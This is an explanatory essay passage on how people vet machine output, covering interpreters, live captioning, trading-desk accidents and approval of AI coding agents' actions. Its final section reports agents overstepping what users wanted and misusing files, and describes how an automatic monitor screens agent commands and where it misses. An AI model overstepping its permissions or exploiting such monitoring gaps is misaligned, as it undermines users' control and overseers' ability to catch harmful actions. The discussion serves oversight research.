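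In *How usable are CAI tools in professional interpreting settings?*, Frittella, Prandi and Rodríguez (2025) asked six experienced interpreters to use SmarTerp for two hours during a real hearing at the European Patent Office. They worked in dummy booths with no audience. The speech was fast and highly technical, and the developers hadn't adapted the speech recognition to patent law, which they would usually do for such a job.

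The interpreters noticed many errors. One saw "claim 1" followed immediately by "claim 1,000,000". Another saw the French word "recours" translated as "appeal", which is often right, but the speaker had used it in a phrase that means "to rely on". The tool offered easy numbers such as "claim 3" but failed on the long patent and application numbers that the interpreters most wanted help with. One interpreter said it was so slow that "any suggestions come too late to be used".

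Some interpreters responded by ignoring the tool when it didn't help, or by looking only at the column they had found useful. One had learned from an earlier trial that "you have to look away from the tool". Ignoring the tool may be sensible when there is perhaps half a second to spare for each suggestion, but it isn't vetting. Choosing one column is closer to vetting, although the interpreter is judging a type of suggestion in advance rather than each one as it appears.

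These are only the interpreters' own accounts. The Patent Office did not allow recording, so nobody could compare the interpretation with the original speech, and interpreters can't report errors they didn't notice. Rodríguez helped to develop SmarTerp, but the other two researchers collected and analysed the data.

An earlier study of SmarTerp, Frittella's *Usability research for interpreter-centred technology*, found the opposite problem. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, even professional interpreters tended to rely on the tool indiscriminately when tested under controlled conditions. They often failed to take in what the speaker was saying or grasp the overall message. They could get a displayed number or name right and still get the rest of the sentence wrong. A score that counts only the displayed items would miss these errors.

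Professionals relied on SmarTerp in one study but not in the other, so experience alone doesn't explain whether people rely on the tool. They probably responded to how well it was working. The doctors in Seoul who overrode nearly every alert and the medical students who obeyed false ones seem to have differed for a similar reason.

People may rely more on the screen when a speaker's accent is difficult. In *Does automatic speech recognition help in consecutive interpreting that involves varying accents?*, Yu and Shao studied 24 students in consecutive interpreting, in which the speaker stops to let the interpreter talk. A live transcript made the students' versions more faithful but slower, with more pauses. Yu and Shao suggest that when the accent was unfamiliar, the students may have relied on the transcript too much, which made their Chinese worse. An unfamiliar accent can also cause the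 software to mishear, so the transcript is harder to check by ear when it is more likely to be wrong.

*Automatic live captioning in simultaneous interpreting* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared live captions with a written text of the speech. The 27 trainees interpreted better with live captions than with no text, but not as well as with the written text. Recognition errors may explain part of this gap. Timing may explain the rest, because captions appear after the words are spoken, while a written text lets the interpreter read ahead.

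Most of these experiments measure only how accurate the interpreting was, so they can't distinguish interpreters who checked the suggestions from those who simply repeated them. Lu and Fantinuoli also point out that most participants in this research are students, and that many papers don't clearly report how well the software performed. Without a record of what was on the screen at each moment, nobody can calculate how often interpreters caught the software's errors.

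### Three ways to make live captions

Broadcasters and event organisers can use recognition software to caption live speech in three ways. In *respeaking*, a trained person listens to the programme and repeats it clearly into the software, dictating the punctuation, then corrects mistakes on screen. In *live correction*, the software transcribes the original audio and one or more people edit the text as it appears. The third way is to show the software's captions unchecked.

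Respeakers have the best basis for checking the text, because they are comparing it with words they have just chosen and said themselves. But they must do this while listening to the next sentence and repeating it, so they have about as little spare attention as interpreters. A live corrector doesn't have to speak, but has to compare the text with someone else's words, which they have heard only once.

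When captions go out unchecked, only viewers can catch the mistakes. Viewers who have some hearing or can lip-read may notice that a caption doesn't match the speech. A deaf viewer who relies entirely on the captions can notice only mistakes that make no sense, so they can't tell when a "not" has been dropped from a sentence that still reads normally.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) write in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* that trained captioners are scarce and expensive. They expect respeaking to lose some of its advantage as software gets better at handling noise and unfamiliar voices, which would let people concentrate on corrections. The work would then become less like interpreting and more like reviewing AI suggestions in other fields.

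### How accuracy is scored

The usual measure of speech recognition accuracy is the *word error rate*, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Every mistake counts the same. If a speaker says "The patient does not need surgery", the caption "The patient does need surgery" has one error in six words, a rate of 17%. The caption "The patient doesn't need surgery" has two errors, one word changed and one missing, so its rate is 33%, although only the first caption could mislead anyone.

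The *NER model*, which many people in live captioning use, allows for this by weighting each error according to its effect on the viewer:

accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions. E stands for edition errors, such as leaving out or changing part of what the speaker said, and R for recognition errors by the software. An assessor deducts 0.25 points for a minor error, 0.5 for one that loses information and 1 for a serious error, which gives viewers false information that they may believe. In a 100-word passage, the assessor would deduct a full point for the missing "not", lowering the score to 99%, and nothing for the harmless "doesn't".

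Captioners generally aim for an NER score of at least 98%. At 150 words a minute, that allows three points of errors every minute, which could be three serious errors or twelve minor ones. The same captions also look much more accurate when measured by NER score than by word error rate. Captions with a word error rate of 9.3% would have an NER score of about 97.7% if every error were minor.

The NTR model, a similar measure for translated speech, counts translation errors instead of edition errors. Tan and colleagues adapted it to score four trainees interpreting medical consultations, and had two assessors judge every passage. Their judgment makes the method more informative than counting words, but also slow and partly subjective.

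*From Captions to Translations*, a paper for television engineers, gives typical NER scores for captions of 97% to 97.5% in 2021 and 98.5% to 99% in 2025. At 150 words a minute, errors fall from about four points a minute to about two. A person correcting the 2025 captions would listen longer between errors, and attention tends to fade when there is little to catch.

NER scores measure only the captions that viewers receive, so they can't show how well the corrector checks the software's output. An inattentive corrector with good software could get the same 99% as an excellent corrector with poor software. An assessor needs the text from both before and after correction to distinguish them.

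### How many errors people correct live

Kuhn and colleagues recruited 75 people, mostly computer science students, none of whom were professional captioners. Sixty of them worked in groups of three to correct automatic captions for a ten-minute German science video, which played at normal speed without stopping. The other 15 just watched the video.

The captions began with a word error rate of 9.3%. Every group improved them, lowering the rate to 6.2% on average, with the best group reaching 5.2% and the worst 7.4%. In a transcript of 1,381 words, that is a drop from about 128 errors to 86. Three people working together removed about a third of the errors, and each person fixed one roughly every 43 seconds.

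This is a net figure, since any new mistakes the editors made count against the ones they fixed. If a group spoiled ten correct words, it must have fixed about 53 errors to end up with 86, a catch rate of 41%. Kuhn and colleagues don't report the two separately, so the false rejection rate is unknown. The editors were clearly checking the text, because random changes would have made it worse, but they left most of the errors in.

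More delay didn't reduce errors. When all three editors heard the audio at the same time, their final captions had an average error rate of 6.2%. When one editor heard it immediately, one after 10 seconds and one after 20, the average was 6.5%. Two other arrangements, in which editors took turns with sections of the text, averaged 6.3% and 5.8%. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

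This result makes sense if the editors lacked time to make the corrections, rather than just starting them too late. The software made an error about every five seconds, or one every 14 seconds for each editor. An editor who takes 20 seconds to notice an error, find it in the text and retype it will fall behind at that rate. Hearing the audio 20 seconds later doesn't help, because the speech still arrives at the same speed. A delay can give editors time to fix an occasional error, but frequent errors require better software or more editors.

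The editors also took in less of the video, answering an average of 4 questions about it correctly, compared with 5.5 for the people who had only watched. Thirty-three editors said they couldn't follow the content at all, and 22 said they had been listening and reading for errors, not for meaning. This could be a serious weakness in a checker, because an editor who is matching sounds with words may catch a misspelt name but miss a wrong word that sounds similar and fits the sentence.

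Kuhn and colleagues are more optimistic. They had told the editors to ignore punctuation and capital letters, but the editors corrected some anyway, reducing punctuation errors by 23%. Kuhn and colleagues take this as a sign that people tend to fix what matters for understanding. If they're right, the captions improved more than the word error rate suggests. Weighting the remaining errors by severity, as the NER model does, would have tested this more directly.

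The researchers also asked 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to rate captions for the same video. They found captions with error rates of about 2% and 5% much easier to understand than captions with 10% or 15%. The corrected captions' error rate, 6.2%, is closer to those of the easier captions, but the participants didn't see the corrected captions or rate any with an error rate between 5% and 9%. Many participants valued human involvement in itself. One said that "a human being should still stand between AI and us", and others found a human captioner's mistakes easier to forgive.

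They also wanted captions to appear with as little delay as possible, partly because many people combine reading with lip-reading or hearing. But if captions appear immediately, viewers may read an error before anyone fixes it, and text that changes while they are reading is distracting. If an editor corrects the captions before they appear, they no longer match the speaker's lips. Kuhn and colleagues measured errors in the finished text, not how long each one stayed on the screen, so viewers of a live event might benefit less than the fall from 9.3% to 6.2% suggests.

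The video was also easy to caption, with one professional speaker and a clear recording. Other studies cited by Kuhn and colleagues found that people removed between 30% and 50% of errors, though not all of those people worked live. Experienced captioners might do better than students trying it for the first time. An employer would need to know what share of errors the staff catch, how many correct words they make wrong and how many seconds of delay they add, but researchers have measured very little of this in real broadcasts.

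## Trading desks: warnings clicked through and limits that held

Trading systems log orders and warnings to the second, and after a serious accident regulators often publish what the logs contain. These accounts give a more detailed picture of individual mistakes than hospitals or broadcasters usually provide. But regulators mostly investigate accidents, so their accounts can't show how often traders are right to dismiss a warning, or how many errors traders catch before anyone else hears of them.

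### What traders are asked to check

A client who wants to sell a corporate bond can send banks an electronic request for a price, and a trader at each bank has a short time to reply. The trader has to offer a price good enough to win and avoid trades that don't suit the desk. *Reinforcement Learning for Corporate Bond Trading*, a 2024 paper, reports that about 60% of electronic trading in these bonds works this way, and describes how a desk could train software on its past requests to help set the price.

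Errors in such prices don't cancel out. If the suggested price is too low, the client sells to another bank and the desk loses one trade, but if it is too high, the client will probably accept. A trader who relays every suggested price will therefore tend to complete the trades in which the desk overpays.

Other traders choose what to sell and how much, enter the order, and respond to any warnings. An algorithm then splits the order into small pieces and decides when to send each one, often too fast for anyone to approve them individually. Other staff watch for trouble on monitoring screens. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays.

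Traders can dismiss a soft warning, as doctors can, but not a *hard block*, which cancels any order over a set limit. A Citigroup order in 2022 triggered both.

### A $58 million sale entered as $444 billion

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined Citigroup's London trading firm a total of £61.6 million for failures that included the events of 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe that morning almost minute by minute.

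On a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The sale would offset part of the risk from a request the bank had received to sell futures on a world share index. One of the tools for building share baskets was down, so at 08:54 the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The form had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

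The trader did check the size of the order, using a field that normally shows the basket's value. The system calculates this by multiplying the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000. This was the number the trader had typed with a minus sign in front, so it could not reveal the mistake. The trader had expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

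At 08:56 a warning box opened with 711 messages, of which 65 concerned hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. Eighteen were visible without scrolling. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed that the remaining 291 orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Orders began reaching Citigroup's execution software at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both boxes in 40 seconds at most.

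The execution software rejected seven orders worth $7 billion, because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. It began selling the other 284, worth $189 billion, in small slices spread over the rest of the day. Four automatic controls then suspended 242 of them, worth $163 billion. One suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. The other 42, worth $24.6 billion, stayed active.

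At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The trader expected to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but the system showed $800 million in the opposite direction, and the figure was growing fast. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after placing the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close.

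### What each layer stopped

| Layer | Who or what had to act | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Value field on the order screen | Trader | Nothing |
| Soft warnings | Trader | Nothing |
| Hard blocks | Software | 58 orders, $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | Trader | Nothing |
| Entry checks in the execution software | Software | 7 orders, $7 billion |
| Controls during the selling | Software | 242 orders, $163 billion |
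| Desk watching the execution software | People | Nothing |
| Second monitoring team | People | Nothing |
| Separate risk system | Trader | What was left of the 42 active orders, $24.6 billion |

Software stopped about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%. When asked to approve the order, the trader did not stop any of it, but was the first person to notice the error once selling had begun. The trader had time to notice because the algorithm sold slowly. It had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled.

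The hard blocks worked partly because the mistake was so large. They applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. A basket a hundredth of the size, $4.4 billion, would still have been 77 times what the trader intended, but its average order would have been about $13 million, and probably few or no orders would have reached those limits. Citigroup's New York desk had also limited the size of the whole basket since 2013. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped a basket of either size. The London desk had no such limit until 11 days after the accident.

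The people monitoring the orders had more time than the trader spent on the two boxes, but did no better. The team that normally watched the execution software was on leave, and a desk that mainly served outside clients was covering. Within six seconds, 284 alerts appeared on its screen, one for each order above $25 million, but the desk did not escalate them. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it called other desks and searched the news for the cause, although the cause was on its own monitoring screen.

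A second team never saw most of the alerts about suspended orders because its system filtered out 226 of the 234. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

Citigroup had an earlier accident in May 2021, when one of its algorithms began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. A software bug had disabled the control that should have detected duplicates, so the monitors received no alert, and the exchange noticed the problem instead. By the time Citigroup stopped the algorithm, it had generated more than a million orders, which would take about half an hour at that rate.

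### Why the trader clicked through

Both regulators blamed the design of the first warning box. It mixed hard blocks and soft warnings in one long list, and traders could override all the soft warnings without scrolling down. The PRA said traders could easily click through these pop-ups. The FCA said well-designed pop-ups help traders to "pause, reflect and appropriately review" an order.

The trader didn't need to read the whole list, which would have taken nearly 24 minutes at two seconds a message. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 a stock, and many of the soft warnings were about single orders above $50 million. Reading one of those should have been enough to show that something was badly wrong.

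The most useful warning, a soft one meant to appear when a whole basket exceeded $100 million, did appear at the bottom of the list. But the data feed was down, so the warning showed only that the total could not be found.

Poor design is a weaker explanation for why the trader clicked through the second box, which showed the total in a short table. The total had twelve digits, and the trader should have expected eight. The trader had just checked the size and seen the expected figure, and may have treated the confirmation as a formality.

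Habit probably played a part too. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed the same kind of warning box and sent an order. The trader later said that traders often received these warnings because of problems with market data and price limits. This warning was correct. A software update had wrongly attached price limits to the firm's own orders, and the box showed that the system would send some of them with limits. The trader discovered the problem only because the orders were taking so long to complete. The loss was minor, but the case is closer than the 2022 accident to a person missing a machine's error.

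*The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that traders may have learned to dismiss the one-click warning box. That fits evidence that hospital doctors close familiar alerts in a few seconds. But neither regulator reports how often the box appeared or how often its warnings mattered, so it is hard to say whether it was usually reasonable to ignore them.

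Lack of time is a weaker explanation. The algorithm was going to spread the sale over the whole day, so another minute of reading would probably have cost the bank little. The trader also had good evidence available on the order screen and in the final box. In this respect, the case resembles a programmer's quick click on a permission prompt more than an emergency dispatcher's decision.

The trader made the mistake in the 2022 order, and the machine's warnings were correct. The case shows how one person responded to correct warnings, so it provides little evidence about whether traders would catch a wrong suggestion from an AI.

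### Nobody counted the good overrides

Hospitals have asked pharmacists to judge whether doctors were right to override alerts. Trading firms could review overrides of soft warnings in the same way, but some have not kept track of them. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that managers of share trading in its European region did not monitor these overrides. They named the order system involved in the 2022 accident as one of the systems affected.

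American exchanges and regulators have found similar gaps. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a broker that had no system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides. Its predecessor had settled similar cases with four regulatory bodies in 2023 and said it had fixed the problem or was fixing it. FX News Group's *J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $750,000 to Nasdaq and FINRA* reports that the firm set many of its limits too high to be effective. For most of the period in question, its written procedures didn't explain how to handle soft warnings.

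High limits produce few warnings, which keeps traders from getting tired of them but lets more errors through without a warning. Low limits do the opposite. A firm can't tell whether its limits are sensible without a record of which overrides were right.

### Knight Capital: present but unable to diagnose the fault

The Citigroup trader took about three and a half minutes to find and cancel the order after seeing the wrong position. Staff at Knight Capital, an American broker, saw an abnormal position early on 1 August 2012 but couldn't find the cause. The US markets regulator, the SEC, explains what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

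Knight's software took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. To prepare for a new trading programme, Knight had to install new code on the eight servers that did this work, but a technician missed one. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new programme reused the setting that switched the old code on. The old code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the code, so it now sent orders without stopping.

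In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

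Knight left its technology team to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began running the old code too, which made the problem worse.

Unlike Knight's staff, the Citigroup trader knew what position to expect and recognised the order that had caused the wrong one. People at Knight could see that something was wrong but had to search several systems for the cause. They could have limited the damage by disconnecting the software from the market before they found it. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have kept them to about $50 million. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect software.

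Knight's staff also had nearly an hour and a half, rather than seconds, to find the fault before the market opened at 09:30. From 08:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to the old code by name. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so they made no difference.

Sometimes even a quick response would be too late. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a January 2023 order to sell 140,000 shares, worth only about $18,000 at $0.13 a share. A coding error let the order skip a limit based on the stock's usual trading volume. The price fell to $0.0002 in less than a minute, and Nasdaq later cancelled 76 trades.

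### Do traders improve on algorithms?

These accidents don't show what happens when a trader refuses an algorithm's recommendation, or whether refusing makes money. Related research on traders and algorithms mostly concerns slower decisions, or people and machines working separately.

*Human vs. Machine* compares professional day traders on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange with trading algorithms. The human traders tended to sell stocks that had risen and hold on to those that had fallen, which hurt their performance. The algorithms showed almost no sign of this habit, known as the *disposition effect*. A trader with this habit might well refuse an algorithm's sound advice to sell a losing stock, but the study can't test that. The exchange registers manual accounts separately from algorithmic ones, which run with no human involvement, so the data include no traders accepting or overriding an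 algorithm's advice.

*Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) reports an investing experiment in which people could let an algorithm trade for them. Few did, but people were more willing to use it if they could override its decisions. Whether they adopted it depended mainly on how well they had done on their own compared with the algorithm. The option to override may get people to use a good algorithm, even if they rarely improve on its decisions. Participants were choosing whether to hand over trading at all, so the results are weak evidence of what a trader does with seconds to judge one price.

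There is some evidence that people improve electronic markets. The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor for several months during the pandemic and relied on electronic trading. A study reported in Money magazine compared the two arrangements and found that trading tended to work better with people on the floor, by measures such as how efficient prices were. But people on the floor also help run auctions and stand ready to buy and sell, so the benefit may have had nothing to do with catching a machine's errors.

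No published study seems to examine whether traders accept or refuse an algorithm's prices within seconds and also measure the effect on returns. A bond desk would be a good place for one. Banks could replay old requests to their traders with some of the suggested prices altered, then compare the traders' answers with what the bonds sold for soon afterwards. They could then measure how often traders catch altered prices, how often they reject sound ones, and how much money each refusal gains or loses.

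### What the rules require

The U.S. market access rule, which Knight broke, requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that are mistaken or exceed set financial limits, so regulators don't rely on the trader to catch every error. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

EU rules require firms that trade with algorithms to limit the price, value and volume of each order, the number of messages they send, and how often a strategy can repeat itself. ESMA says these limits must include hard blocks, which no one on the trading desk can override and which traders may not evade by splitting an order into smaller ones.

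ESMA strongly recommends soft warnings but doesn't require them. It advises firms to make traders do something active before dismissing one, such as re-entering the order's details. It also wants repeated warnings to alert the staff who monitor trading, so that the decision doesn't rest with the trader alone. Re-entering the details might have helped Citigroup's trader, although someone who chose the wrong box once could do so again.

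Under an ESMA briefing, trading is algorithmic if software has set the price, timing or quantity, even if a person authorises every order. The firm needs the same controls with or without that approval. The briefing isn't binding, but it means that a firm can't expect to avoid automatic limits by adding an approval button.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade on their own account. All had adequate automatic checks on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were mostly in the people and procedures around those checks. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge their trading, and it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for the controls. At some firms, a few people had to investigate a large number of alerts about possible market abuse.

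The FCA relied mainly on firms' own assessments, documents and meetings, so its review shows more clearly that controls existed than how well people used them. It praised the practice at some firms of re-reviewing a random sample of the market-abuse alerts their staff have closed. Reviewing a random sample of the soft warnings that traders override would likewise produce better evidence of how well people use those controls.

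The EU's main trading law and its detailed rules on algorithms apply to AI systems that trade, though neither mentions AI specifically. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify AI trading as high-risk, so its strict obligations for high-risk systems don't apply.

ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that the firm has never tested. A trader approving the model's orders one at a time would probably struggle to notice the change, because each order might look much like the last.

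## Approving the actions of AI agents: what repetition does to attention

A programmer who uses a coding agent also approves a machine's actions one at a time, but the agent waits for an answer and no market moves in the meantime. People still tend to answer within seconds. The largest test of whether they catch problems comes from a company that makes one of these agents.

### What the prompt shows

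When a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why a test is failing, the agent can read and search the project's files without asking permission. Before it changes a file or runs a command, it shows a *permission prompt* with the proposed action. The programmer can allow the action once, refuse it, or choose not to see prompts of that kind again. This was the default for most users until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this way of working requires a lot of clicking, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

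A single task can need many commands, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. Reading 200 prompts for eight seconds each would take about 27 minutes a day. If one prompt in 2,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), the developer would see a dangerous one about once every ten days, after nearly four and a half hours of reading.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about approving AI agents' actions and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another clicked through because of a delivery deadline. So there is sometimes time pressure, but it comes from the project's schedule rather than from a time limit on the prompt.

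Reading a prompt carefully doesn't always help, because it shows the command but not its effects. For example, it may name a script without showing which files the script will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that the user's review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision (some reports involved both). People rarely report a bad command they refused, so these numbers can't show how often review works.

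### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one routine prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

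The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic check, which blocked 937 of them (89%) and did equally well however long the session had been. The check is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons more carefully about any action it has flagged. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user.

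Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to work out the other two cells of this table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The check missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers refused six of these, but would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

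The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, with each harmless prompt making the next seem less worth reading. It is stronger evidence than most hospital evidence on alert fatigue because it shows how well people responded, not just how fast.

Still, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts. Someone who approves everything without reading probably gets through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. Repetition during the session can explain only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps they had picked up the habit of approving without reading in other work, or didn't understand the commands, or didn't think the commands mattered in a test.

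The study also lacks a false rejection rate. If testers refused 3% of routine prompts, as Claude Code's users do in ordinary work, their d′ would be about 0.8 overall. It would fall from 0.9 early in a session to 0.2 late in it, when testers would hardly be distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones.

### How much the result proves

The sample of 1,053 testers is large enough that the true rate for similar people in this setting is probably between 12% and 16%.

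The setting is a bigger worry, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent is working in a controlled environment, and 31% of survey respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects. Programmers with real files at stake would probably refuse more than 13.6%. It is hard to guess how much more, and the testers had two advantages over such programmers: they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous.

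Anthropic was also justifying a product change. In the post, it announces that the automatic check will replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team users, and promotes the extra work that customers get done with it. The check did worse in the company's previous tests. These used 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and an earlier version of the check let 17% of the actions through. Some of those cases were collected only because an employee had refused the action, so people evidently do catch some bad actions in real work.

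Anthropic also studied ordinary use by having a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users had chosen which check to use. If cautious people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if the two checks were equally good.

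Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about defending against malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If people catch one dangerous command in seven, they would have to check a few important changes much more carefully than routine prompts for this advice to make sense.

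### Why people reject plans but approve commands

There is some sign that people still read the requests they approve. In ordinary use, they approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Users who had stopped reading would approve both. The intensive-care doctors in Boston were similarly selective about which kinds of alert they overrode.

Programmers can check a plan against what they wanted, which gives them the independent evidence a reviewer needs. To judge a command, they have to predict its effects on a computer, often while thinking about something else. Plans also tend to come before the work starts, when the task is still fresh in programmers' minds.

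A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The most common reasons developers gave for stepping in while an agent was working were that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers mostly step in because the agent is doing the wrong job, which shows first in its plan.

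But the 39% rejection rate doesn't show how often users catch flawed plans. Perhaps about 39% of plans need changing and only about 3% of commands do, in which case users could be equally careful with both. Users may also reject a plan that contains no error because they want a different approach. The tester experiment shows that people weren't careful with commands, at least in that setting, but Anthropic reports no matching experiment with flawed plans. Planting a few flawed plans among good ones would show whether people read plans more carefully than commands or just have more opinions about them.

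### Eight seconds and a plain description

People can do much better than 13.6% while spending a few seconds on each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

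They refused 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

| | Unwanted actions refused | Wanted actions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.8 |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

Yan's figure may understate how well people checked. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. They refused 68% of the other actions. Some of the remaining approvals may also have reflected real preferences, since a person can decide on the spot that they want travel insurance.

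Several differences could explain the gap between the two experiments. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, so people didn't have to work out what a command would do. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had nothing else to do, had answered questions about their preferences beforehand, and finished after 18 decisions, long before the point where Anthropic's testers did worst. Because these conditions all differed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the wording.

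Nothing real was at stake for Yan's participants either, so low stakes alone don't make people approve everything. This makes low stakes a weaker excuse for the testers.

### Reviewing the same agents for months

Code review gives people more information than a permission prompt does. The agent submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a project, and the reviewer can read exactly what would change. The review takes minutes or longer, and the request may wait for hours before anyone opens it.

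In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. The share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code.

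The shift wasn't universal. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. That conclusion seems premature, since reviewers have less to say about good code and would also comment less if the agents had improved. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out improvement.

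Reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against steady improvement in the agents as the explanation. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem because the researchers knew which code was wrong. This laboratory study gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants had been told that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code, and they could take several minutes over each task.

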